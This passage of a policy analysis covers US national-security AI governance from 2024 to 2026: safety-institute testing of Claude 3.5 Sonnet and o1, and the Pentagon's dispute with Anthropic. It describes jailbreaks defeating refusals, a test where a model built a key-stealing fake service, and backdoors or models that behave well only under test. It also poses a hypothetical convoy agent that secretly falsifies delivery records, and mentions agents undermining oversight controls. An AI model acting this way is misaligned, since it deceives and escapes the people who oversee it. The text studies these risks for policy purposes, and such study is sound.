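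Railroad engineers can make this calculation because they know the hazard and can measure how much a better brake reduces it. Developers of a language model have no comparable formula and can't be sure they have found all the hazards. Compatibility can increase speed without improving safety. If two railroads build their tracks to the same width, trains can travel farther without stopping, even if neither railroad improves its brakes.

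Another problem with promising that assurance will not slow anyone down is that a test every system passes gives users no reason to trust the ones that passed. To earn users' confidence, officials must be willing to reject systems that someone wants to use, and the framework directed officials to do so when the evidence was poor. The framework evidently allowed for the possibility of delay, since one ground for a waiver was that a safeguard would impede critical operations. The nuclear clause had a different purpose. Keeping a person involved in a nuclear decision may well slow it down, but almost anyone would accept that delay.

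Sullivan and the official offered no measurements to support their argument. The official said only that the government had seen less experimentation where policy was unclear. Sullivan also justified safeguards by saying that America could not lead the world in AI if people did not trust its systems. Officials said on the call that responsible use mattered "not just for its own sake," which implies that they also valued it for its own sake.

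### Reactions in 2024

Reporters raised objections on the White House call before the memorandum was public. One of them, Katrina Manson, pointed out that the United States was already using an AI targeting program called Maven to support strikes in the Middle East. She asked whether the government would consider a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Officials referred her to the new framework, the directive on weapons, and the political declaration on military AI, but did not say whether they would support a ban.

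Patrick Tucker of Defense One cited a new paper by Meredith Whittaker and others at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. As he summarized it, commercial AI tools produce too many false positives and invented answers for national security work, and some of their training data may come from brokers of Americans' personal information. An official replied that agencies would accredit systems for particular missions, run pilots and keep updating the framework. On personal data, the official pointed to efforts to stop foreign adversaries from buying it.

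The official's answer on errors was reasonable, since accreditation and pilots can show whether a tool suits a job. The answer on privacy was weaker, because blocking sales to China does not address an American agency's use of a model trained on the same data. A more accurate model could also make the intrusion worse.

Outside coverage focused on the balance between national security and rights. Miller and Lennett (2024), in *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy*, reported that the administration wanted to "galvanize" federal adoption of AI. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated the memorandum. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024) introduced it as an attempt to balance advanced AI with national security and human rights.

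### The replacement in 2026

NSM-25 seems to have remained formally in force for 16 months after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, although it relied on definitions from that order. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and also orders a rewrite of the weapons directive. NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework existed to carry out section 4 of NSM-25, so it was almost certainly rescinded too. Neither NSM-25 nor the framework gave anyone a right to enforce it in court.

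The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) gave two reasons, saying that Biden's memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and had encouraged dangerous dependence on single vendors. The first complaint probably refers to the rules on discrimination and to the framework's instruction that chief AI officers promote equity and inclusion. The basis for the second is hard to find in the text. Biden had ordered agencies to encourage competition and seek a wide range of AI systems. He had also encouraged them to share general-purpose systems, which could have favored a few large suppliers, but the White House cited no case of this happening.

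NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption, though Sullivan had defended safeguards partly by promising that they would speed it up. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. This makes the Biden policy sound more cautious than it was, since Sullivan had also demanded that America deploy AI faster than its rivals. The two administrations differed less over speed than over which safeguards were worth keeping.

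The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, objected that the new memorandum paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy, and criticized it in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the 2023 weapons directive, and Vinh Nguyen assessed the memorandum in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. They agreed that it revoked some of Biden's restrictions, and noted in their full title that it leaves matters unresolved.

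The public text still forbids unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor free speech, and it holds commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. But it has no equivalent of the nuclear clause, the conditions on casualty estimates, or the list of high-impact uses. Other policies may still impose similar limits, and Trump ordered a classified annex.

NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not define AI safety. "Robustness" includes performance outside a system's intended conditions, an idea that the Defense Department had dropped from its principles in 2020. NSPM-11 restores it. "Controllability" is the ability to monitor and correct a system. "Steerability" is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.

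Steerability is closer to alignment than any of Biden's nine risks, because it concerns the objectives a system pursues and what happens inside it. Trump also told agencies to prioritize research on it. But the new terms leave out malicious use, which Biden's definition had covered. A perfectly steerable model will help a terrorist unless its developers have also taught it to refuse. A model can also be steerable even if its developers have steered it incorrectly.

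The memorandum leaves the details to later documents. A new policy for governing AI in national security systems was due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and was to resemble the civilian rules as far as appropriate. The National Security Agency, the Defense Department and the director of national intelligence had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI. The White House ordered a review of those methods before publication, which it required only "where appropriate," so outsiders may never learn how agencies are supposed to test for steerability.

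## The tasks given to the AI Safety Institute

In section 3.3 of the October 2024 memorandum, President Biden made the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the government's main contact with companies that build frontier models and told it to lead unclassified testing of those models before release. The testing was voluntary, so the institute could not demand a model or delay a launch. But it had already announced testing agreements with two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk.

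### Orders and deadlines

The White House set due dates for most of the tasks, counting from the day Biden signed the memorandum. All the dates fell after Trump took office on January 20, 2025. The main ones were these:

| Due in 2025 | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| February 21 | Be able to run rapid classified tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks | National Security Agency (NSA) |
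| February 21 | Seek a similar ability to test for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department |
| April 22 | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release | AISI |
| April 22 | Issue guidance for developers | AISI |
| April 22 | Develop or recommend benchmarks | AISI |
| April 22 | Complete first nuclear evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it | Energy Department |
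| May 22 | Plan future classified tests for chemical and biological threats | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI |
| July 21 | Report findings to the president, then at least once a year | AISI, and the Energy Department on nuclear risk |

The institute had to "pursue" preliminary tests, "subject to private sector cooperation," so it could arguably have complied even if the companies it asked had refused. The guidance had to explain how to measure whether a model could help make chemical or biological weapons or automate cyberattacks. It also had to cover harassment, impersonation and ways to check that safeguards work. The benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, had to measure general abilities such as mathematics, coding and reasoning.

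In its annual report, the institute had to summarize test findings, state whether any problems had needed fixing and whether the fixes worked, and assess whether its own methods were adequate. That assessment would have helped the president decide how much weight to give the findings.

Other agencies had to send the institute their safety test results within 30 days. If any agency found that someone could use a model to do significant harm to the public, the institute would tell the developer and pass on recommendations, which the developer was free to ignore.

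### Capabilities and dispositions

The institute's tests had to assess whether a model could:

- help with offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously
- automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities

The institute could add other risks. The entries on cyber operations and weapons mainly concern people misusing a model. Autonomous malicious behavior is closer to misalignment, because a model that can attack a hospital's computers by itself is dangerous whether a criminal ordered the attack or training gave the model a goal that the attack would serve. Automated development is also close to misalignment, since a model with a bad goal might pass it on to the models it builds, and could build them faster than people could examine them.

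But the order was to test capabilities, and misalignment is about what a model is disposed to do. An evaluator can test a capability by telling a model to break into a server and recording whether it succeeds. To test whether the model is disposed to break in, the evaluator would give it an ordinary job, leave a server poorly protected and watch whether it broke in without being told to.

Capability results still matter to someone worried about misalignment. A model that can't break into a server even with an expert's help is unlikely to manage it alone, whatever its goals. This argument holds only while models fail such tests, and only if the evaluators got the models' best performance.

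### One model, two routes

Under section 3.3(d), the institute's responsibilities "do not extend to" evaluating AI for agencies' own national security use, so the agencies kept that job. The NSA and the Energy Department were responsible for classified work on dangers to the public. The NSA's AI Security Center was to test how far misuse of a model could accelerate cyberattacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, was to test models unmodified and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make them more dangerous. The division of labor depended on the purpose of a test, so a military agency such as the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, could test AI for its own use or for danger to the public.

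A hypothetical case illustrates the gap this left. A developer gives a model to the institute, which tests it on hacking challenges and biology questions. The NSA runs cyber tests, and the Energy Department tests the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. The evaluators find that the model can take over a poorly protected server in three out of ten attempts. The developer trains the model to refuse hacking requests, then releases it.

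In June, an Army logistics office wants to use the model to plan supply convoys. It compares the model's schedules with those of experienced planners, runs it in an exercise and trains the staff. The schedules are good. The office connects the model to the delivery database and tells it to get as many convoys as possible marked "on time."

Nobody has checked whether the model would break into the database and change the records without being asked. The institute and the NSA know that the model can hack when asked, and the Army knows that it writes good schedules. The developer trained it to refuse requests for hacking, but no one in the logistics office has made such a request.

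Either side could have looked for this problem, but neither had a specific order to, and each might reasonably have assumed the other had looked.

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI and the UK AI Safety Institute jointly tested two models in late 2024. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, two days before Biden signed the memorandum. The second was OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. The institutes gave each company their initial findings before the model's release.

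NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four methods: written questions, agent tasks, probing by experts, and attempts to get past the model's safeguards. In an agent task, software sends the model its instructions and a record of the steps so far. The model proposes a command, and the software runs it on an isolated virtual computer and returns the result. This continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit.

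Many of the cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player has to exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden string of text. The main published scores were:

| Model | Test | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Sonnet | Hacking tasks at the level of an apprentice (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Sonnet | Improving machine-learning programs (US) | 57% | 48% |
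| Sonnet | Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| o1 | 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | Hacking tasks for a technical non-expert (UK) | 79% | 90% |

On the machine-learning test, zero meant no improvement on the starting program and 100 percent usually meant matching the best human result.

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes' technical report on Sonnet, *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024), found no statistically significant difference between the new model and the older Sonnet on machine learning. It also gives the best comparison score as 48 percent in its summary but 46 percent in its table of results.

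On multiple-choice biology questions about practical research, Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. These results are useful for judging a model's potential, though a person who wanted a biological weapon would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

The tests of the two more alarming hazards were indirect. For automated AI development, the American institute used nine tasks, including predicting house prices and identifying sea creatures in photographs. None involved building a dangerous model. The evaluators reasoned that a model with these engineering skills might help someone build a specialized system for causing harm, even if the model couldn't cause that harm itself.

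In one more plainly malicious task, British testers instructed the model to build a fake version of Anthropic's service that would steal users' access keys. The new Sonnet succeeded in 20 percent of attempts and the older one in 50 percent. The task was scored as pass or fail, so the newer model might have been less skilled or might have refused more often.

The institutes did examine one disposition, Sonnet's willingness to refuse harmful requests. The American team used publicly available "jailbreaks," prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse, and got past the safeguards in most cases. The British team also routinely got past them. Even if a model refuses harmful requests, it can still misbehave while carrying out legitimate ones.

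The o1 results, published as another *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024), show how much this kind of testing differs from reliability testing. The American evaluators gave o1 ten attempts at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. It solved three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models could solve, but on one of them it succeeded in only one of its ten attempts.

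A model that succeeds in 30 percent of attempts has a 97 percent chance of solving the task at least once in ten independent attempts, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ is about 0.97. The 97 percent is the right measure for a hacker, who can keep trying until something works, while a commander who needs the software to work the first time would care about the 30 percent. A model could therefore concern the institute even if it is too unreliable to pass an Army acceptance test.

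Cyber specialists from the NSA, a defense agency, and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) contributed to the o1 evaluation. They read records of the models' attempts and gave opinions on how hard and realistic the challenges were and what the results implied about real attacks. This provided some of the cooperation that Biden had ordered, but it was not the NSA's separate classified testing.

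The version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. It also had trouble using software tools, so a better version might have scored higher. The o1 report gives the model's apprentice-level score as 46 percent in one place and 36 percent in another. Both reports state that their results do not indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release." In defense terms, the institutes supplied test evidence but no assurance case, because they had no defined use to make a case about.

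The institute thus reached its target of two models more than four months early, if the Sonnet tests count. They probably should, because the order set a deadline but no starting date. The institute did not cover every hazard on the list, since neither published evaluation had a section on chemical weapons or tested for malicious behavior that nobody had requested.

### Guidance and benchmarks

The institute published a first draft of its guidance for developers in July 2024, three months before the memorandum. It released a second draft on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump took office. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until mid-March. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version, so the institute only partly completed this task.

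The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) sets seven voluntary objectives for developers. They should identify possible misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft where necessary, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterward and disclose what they have done. The institute wanted them to concentrate on "marginal risk," the danger a model adds to what already exists. A chatbot adds little risk by repeating a recipe from a library book but could add a great deal by correcting a novice's failed experiment.

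The institute acknowledged that these measurements can establish little. It warned that a model's performance on one task may not predict its performance on another, even when the two look related, and that inexpensive early tests may suggest a danger that more realistic ones don't confirm. The Defense Department faces much the same problems when it takes a model tested for one use and applies it to another.

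A footnote in the institute's guidance excludes "accidental AI harms to public safety." The omission is significant because Biden had asked for guidance on risks to safety in general, and the memorandum's definition of AI safety included accidents and unintended behavior. In another footnote, the institute quotes Executive Order 14110's warning about models that evade human control through deception. But the guidance would not apply to a model that did this without a malicious person directing it, or to the convoy planner that changes its own delivery records.

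The institute could defend this choice because misuse is easier to define and developers already had some methods for measuring it. NIST had also published broader guidance on AI risk, which the draft cites. Still, the draft left the question closest to alignment for another document.

The institute produced less for the benchmark task. It used public benchmarks in its own tests, which might count as recommending them under a loose reading of the order. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Scale AI, the company CDAO had hired to test language models for military work. The first benchmark from that partnership did not appear until 2026, long after the deadline.

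That benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models averaged about 50 percent accuracy, and the best reached about 67 percent. They usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dangerous. DualChem helps fill the gap on chemical risk, but it doesn't measure the general abilities Biden had listed.

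### The TRAINS taskforce

On November 20, 2024, AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brought agencies together to research and test models. NIST (2024) presented it as a way to carry out the memorandum. AISI led it, with members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

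The task force's Defense Department members included CDAO and the NSA (Defense One, *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security*, 2024). CDAO was therefore helping to test models for dangers to the public while also promoting their use by the military. Ten national laboratories also joined, according to PNNL (2024), one of the ten. These laboratories have scientists who understand nuclear, chemical and biological hazards better than most AI companies do.

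TRAINS connected the two routes. A CDAO official who learned there that a model was good at breaking into networks could warn an office that planned to connect the model to a network. Any such warning would depend on the officials taking part, because the exclusion clause still left decisions about use to the agency.

MeriTalk listed "conventional military capabilities" among the subjects for testing, along with nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks and critical infrastructure. The memorandum's list of hazards for the institute did not include conventional capabilities. Testing them probably meant checking whether a model could help an enemy plan an attack or design a weapon, since judging its usefulness to American forces was outside the institute's job. An evaluator might use the same test for both purposes, because a model that can plan a good ambush could help either an enemy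 or the Army.

### From AISI to CAISI

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025, that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations" had too often operated "under the guise of national security." AISI's tests had been voluntary and did not determine whether a model could be sold.

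CAISI kept much of the institute's job, according to the web version of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It would still be the industry's main contact in government, make voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations. It would also develop test methods and carry out evaluations with the Defense Department and other agencies.

The hazards assigned to the institute changed more. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Biden had named those three and "system autonomy." The words "such as" leave room for other hazards, but misalignment is hard to demonstrate before it causes trouble, so a narrow reading of "demonstrable" would give it lower priority. Lutnick also left out the tests for privacy, discrimination and free expression that Biden had allowed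 where appropriate.

In place of earlier tasks, CAISI got more work on foreign competition. It was to compare American and rival systems, which led to its evaluations of Chinese models. It was also to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. A backdoor is a hidden instruction that makes a system misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. A similar worry in alignment is that a model will behave well in tests and badly later, and methods for finding one problem might help find the other. Somebody plants a backdoor deliberately, but an American model could behave in the same way without anyone having intended it.

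CAISI's first annual report to the president was due on July 21, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement. The memorandum did not require publication, so the lack of a public report doesn't show that CAISI missed the deadline. The Energy Department's nuclear assessment was also for the president, and the NSA's tests were meant to be classified, so these agencies could have done everything Biden asked without outsiders knowing. The rescission of the memorandum on June 5, 2026, ended the reporting requirement about six weeks before a second report would have been due.

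### More testing, less publication

In May 2026, CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models, which is far more than the two tests Biden asked for.

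Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions helps evaluators find out what a model could do if someone defeated its safeguards, but it gives them less evidence about the version that customers, including the military, would use.

The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from across the government. Biden had assigned the unclassified work to the institute and the classified work to other agencies. TRAINS was still meeting, so the Defense Department's members could still take part. But deciding whether a model suits a military job remained a separate matter.

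CAISI was poorly equipped to do more. It hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The head of NIST then served as acting director. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. During 2026 it also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI.

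The center had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published results it would be hard to tell whether they had. The Sonnet and o1 reports had contained errors and weak comparisons, but readers could find them because the institutes had published their methods and scores.

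The same problem affects the White House's plan for testing. In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not publish the framework, according to CBS News (2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A test of hacking ability would show whether a model could do what those agents did, but finding out whether it would do so without instructions would take a different test.

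The center came closest to addressing that problem later in 2026, when it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. The practices cover agents that act without instructions and undermine the controls meant to limit a task or preserve human oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm the agent is contained before letting it resume work, and notify the government.

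This is much closer to misalignment than anything in the 2025 draft guidance, which excluded accidents. It also applies earlier than the Defense Department's "Governable" principle, which covers systems already in use, but both depend on someone noticing the behavior.

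## The 2025 contracts with AI companies and the dispute over usage limits

In July 2025 CDAO awarded contracts to four companies that build frontier models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Less than eight months later, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. The company had refused to lift two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude.

### The July 2025 awards

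CDAO capped each contract at $200 million, so the four companies could receive at most $800 million in total, and possibly much less (CDAO, 2025). CDAO wanted them to help develop "agentic AI workflows," or ways of working with AI agents. Breaking Defense (2025) described agentic AI as the next frontier after the generative AI that Task Force Lima had studied. Doug Matty, then head of CDAO, said the products would support warfighting, intelligence and office systems.

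CDAO praised the companies for addressing the risks of frontier AI as well as its benefits. Its announcement included no terms for testing the agents or limiting what they could do, though the contracts may contain some.

Such terms matter more for agents than for chatbots because the risk that a language model will depart from its developers' goals grows when it acts with little or no supervision. The department did not dispute this in court, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It also did not dispute that models can produce responses that "diverge from the goals of the people that trained them," which is close to a definition of misalignment. However, leaving these statements undisputed in a lawsuit did not make them department policy.

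Anthropic's contract was for two years. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. A defense agency had cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects after vetting it for 18 months.

### Limits in contracts, models and filters

An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic's policy applied to the Defense Department through the companies that supplied Claude on their platforms and agreed to the policy's terms.

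A limit on how a model is used can be written into a contract, trained into the model, or enforced by a filter. For example, an intelligence officer might ask a model to combine phone-location records with social media posts and name everyone who attended a protest in Ohio. If only a contract forbids this, the model produces the list, and the developer can object to the breach only if it finds out. If the developer has trained the model to refuse, the officer gets no list, but the model may also refuse a legitimate request to identify members of a militia abroad. A filter is separate software that examines requests or answers and can block them. Whoever runs the filter can adjust it without retraining the model, and can also switch it off.

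Anthropic used all three methods in its commercial product, but had much less control over the government version, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described it:

| Limit | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably | Anthropic can't alter a model after delivery and can only supply a new one |
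| Filter | Software detects harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervenes | Software records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and has no power to intervene |
| Contract | The standard usage policy | Fewer restrictions, but still no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

The military policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, so Anthropic was not refusing military work in general. The company had no technical means of enforcing the two remaining bans and could not see how the department used the model.

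Technical limits meant for the public can block legitimate work, such as disease researchers' questions about dangerous pathogens. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

A usage policy governs how people use a model, so it is a poor defense against misalignment. If the AI convoy planner falsified its delivery records without being asked, its users would not have violated the policy. Training is meant to shape how a model tends to behave, but American and British testers had routinely bypassed the refusals trained into Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

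### Lawful use and "imperfect alignment"

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the department's objection to usage policies a general rule in the Department of War's AI strategy. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services.

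Hegseth's clause does not permit illegal acts, but the law allows a wide range of uses. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. A developer that bans them therefore sets a stricter limit than the department's own rules, and the clause would remove that limit.

In the heading above this order, he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" about responsible AI. Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" he wanted to eliminate. That slightly overstates the text, in which he redefined the term but did not list it as a blocker. He did list test and evaluation, alongside "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding." He also created a board that would meet monthly and could waive requirements not set by statute.

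Elsewhere in the strategy, Hegseth wrote that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He didn't define alignment. The sentence appears in a passage on the race for military AI, and many readers will take "imperfect alignment" to mean that models may not do what people intend. But Hegseth also used the verb "align" for policies that agree with one another, and officials often use the noun for agreement between offices, so he may have meant only that the department should not wait for every office to agree. If he did mean the behavior of models, he treated misalignment as a risk worth taking, without estimating either risk.

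Whether skipping some tests to field a tool sooner is worthwhile depends on the tool. Suppose the shortcut gets a tool into use three months early, each month is worth $1 million, and the chance of a serious error rises by 2 percentage points. If the tool drafts travel orders and an error costs $100,000, the department gains $3 million at an expected cost of $2,000. If the tool is an agent that helps direct strikes, and an error does harm equivalent to $1 billion, the expected cost is $20 million for the same $3 million gain. Hegseth applied the same rule to both kinds of tool. His priority projects included the office chatbots on GenAI.mil and a network of agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution."

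He also wanted vendors to be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. A new version of Claude replaces the old one, so evidence about the old model may not hold for the new one. To finish within 30 days, a tester who needed 3,000 failure-free trials would have to run 100 a day. Testers could do that easily if software can mark the answers, but it would be close to impossible if each trial were a field exercise.

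### How the talks broke down

The dispute with Anthropic had begun the previous fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

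The department held that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael also raised a practical objection. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 4 meeting to call them "in real time" if it needed an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, his complaint was fair, because a commander can't depend on a tool that may require a phone call to its maker. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

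Amodei replied that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the department did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a supply-chain risk designation implies that Claude endangers military systems, while using the Defense Production Act implies that it is essential to them.

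Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phaseout for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later and said no military contractor could do any business with the company.

### Unreliable, or wrong even if reliable

Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet do certain tasks well enough, and that some uses were wrong regardless of its performance. It often made both arguments in the same document.

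Anthropic's case on autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. It told the Defense Department that Claude could not yet reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* gives the same reason for Amodei's position. The department also understands safety as reliability and has procedures for assessing it. It could test Claude in a particular weapon against realistic decoys and civilian vehicles, then send the results to senior review. If a later model passed, this argument would no longer apply to that weapon.

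Anthropic's argument about surveillance combined a concern about reliability with an objection to the use itself. The company warned that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended," a failure engineers could measure and perhaps fix. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address," an objection that would remain even if Claude's errors were fixed.

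If an agency used a model to sort 250 million adults by whether they took part in protests, an error rate of one in 1,000 would mislabel 250,000 people. Eliminating those errors should satisfy someone who objects only to the mislabeling, but it should increase the concern of anyone who objects to the government keeping such a list, because the list would then be accurate.

Amodei defended the limits sometimes on technical grounds and sometimes on moral ones. In a January email he told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes," and did not second-guess military expertise. That month he also published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism." Anthropic later said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values." A company can honestly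 hold both views, but the department had some reason to doubt that good test results would end the disagreement.

The department's answer, "all lawful uses," was also incomplete. It settled who decides whether a use is acceptable but left open whether Claude can do the job, and a lawful strike can still hit the wrong target. A developer knows things about its model's failures that a buyer may not, so the department had good reason to want Anthropic's technical warnings even if it rejected the company's moral ones. It could have accepted them as evidence for its own testers without giving Anthropic a veto.

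### The case for calling Anthropic a risk

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, using two laws that let him exclude risky suppliers. In a four-page supporting memorandum, Michael had called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behavior during an operation.

In the lawsuit, Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it could not access a model running on the department's systems, read its prompts or shut it down. The department then shifted from warning that Anthropic might disable Claude to warning that the company might "poison" a future version before delivering it.

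That fear resembles alignment researchers' worry that a model may behave well only in tests. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, observed that the department and its contractors test every new Claude model before using it, and that the department had not explained in its record why this would fail to catch hidden biases. Alignment researchers could have explained that a model with a hidden trigger can pass any test that doesn't include the trigger, but this applies to every supplier's models. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference was its distrust of Anthropic.

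The government's actions also suggested less fear than Michael expressed. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that "we are very close here." In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. By then a preliminary injunction had blocked the government from carrying out the measures challenged in California, so the agency's use of Mythos may show only that it wanted the model and could get it.

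### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9 because Congress had assigned challenges under the two laws to different courts. It won the California case in August and lost the Washington case in September.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, mostly for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the department, 2–1 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
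| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct in dispute | Whether Anthropic might "subvert" a system | Whether Anthropic might "manipulate" a product |
| Limits the judges stressed | Contract terms that Anthropic stated openly | Restrictions that Anthropic trained into Claude |

Lin held that the law was aimed at covert sabotage and did not cover a supplier that argued openly about contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. The department had also skipped steps in its own regulations, which called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

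In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a group that supports Trump's policies, argued that she gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. The wording of Anthropic's bans could create such uncertainty. Some ship defenses shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for approval of each shot, and a contractor adding Claude to one might not know whether a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" applied. That is a good reason to negotiate a clearer clause or buy another product, but it does not show that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

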